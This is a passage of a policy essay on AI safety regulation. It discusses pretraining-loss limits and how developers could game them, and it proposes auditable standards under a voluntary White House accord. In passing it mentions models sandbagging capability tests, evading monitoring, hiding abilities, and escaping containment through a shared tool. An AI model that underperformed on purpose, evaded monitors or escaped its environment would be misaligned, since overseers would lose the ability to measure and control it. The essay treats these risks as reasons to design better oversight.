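| o1 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 could therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Pretraining then improved sharply, so loss may be a more informative measure now.

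Kaplan also warned that developers could easily worsen the loss figure without weakening the model. For example, the figure depends on tokenization, the way a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, with a total loss of 500. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5, and their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. An auditor can correct for this by measuring loss per character, which is the same for both.

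Other tricks are harder to correct. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model trained never to produce the letter "Z". The model would have infinite perplexity, because it gives some real text a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover expect auditors to catch anything that crude, but subtler changes to the data or training objective might be hard to classify as cheating. Auditors might have to train the model further to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden.

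A limit can also change what developers work on. Kaplan expects a cap on pretraining to push them towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from people's intentions. Larsen and colleagues worry that developers would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, so capabilities could jump once somebody lifted or broke the limit. They support the proposal anyway, because a delay is valuable in itself and companies could add further limits later. They also want a third party to judge compliance, a requirement Pachocki did not specify.

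Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Using several measures makes sense because they become available at different times:

| Measure | When the developer knows it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Misses more efficient methods |
| Pretraining loss | After pretraining | Misses gains from reinforcement learning |
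| Capability tests | After full training | A model may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging |

A regulator could use compute to decide when to require notice before training, loss to decide how closely to watch the next stage, and capability tests to decide whether the developer may use or release the model. Crossing any one threshold should start an assessment, and a developer that has other evidence of danger should not be excused because its model crosses none of them.

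### The accord's standards for January 2027

In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By the end of December, each company is to set up its own model-safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date, each company also aims to have independent board members check whether it is keeping its promises.

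As of 6 December the pledges remained voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors' work itself has no deadline. The companies still have time to choose wording that an auditor could use.

Each company should have its auditor a month before its standards are due, so it could ask the auditor what evidence would prove a breach of each draft clause. A clause such as "We maintain appropriate containment" would fail this test because it doesn't define a breach. A clause that listed only OpenAI's current measures (no live internet access during frontier training and a halt within 35 seconds) would be easy to check, but a model that escaped through a tool it shared with another project might not breach the clause.

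In a three-layer requirement, the purpose could be to keep a model from acting outside the environment its developers chose. The duty could require the company to use its strongest available model to test that environment before each training run, record every escape, and delay the run until it has fixed the cause. OpenAI's two measures would go in the dated list. The new safety team could be responsible for the list, and the board committee could check whether any review was overdue.

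These standards may also mention perplexity. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that a discussion of perplexity could further the accord's goals. Any agreed number should also go in the list, with a review date early enough to update it when training methods next change.

Washington is considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, a regulator could adopt well-written purposes and duties with few changes. It would have to give the lists of techniques to an independent owner, though, because a company that controls its own list can remove any technique that becomes expensive.
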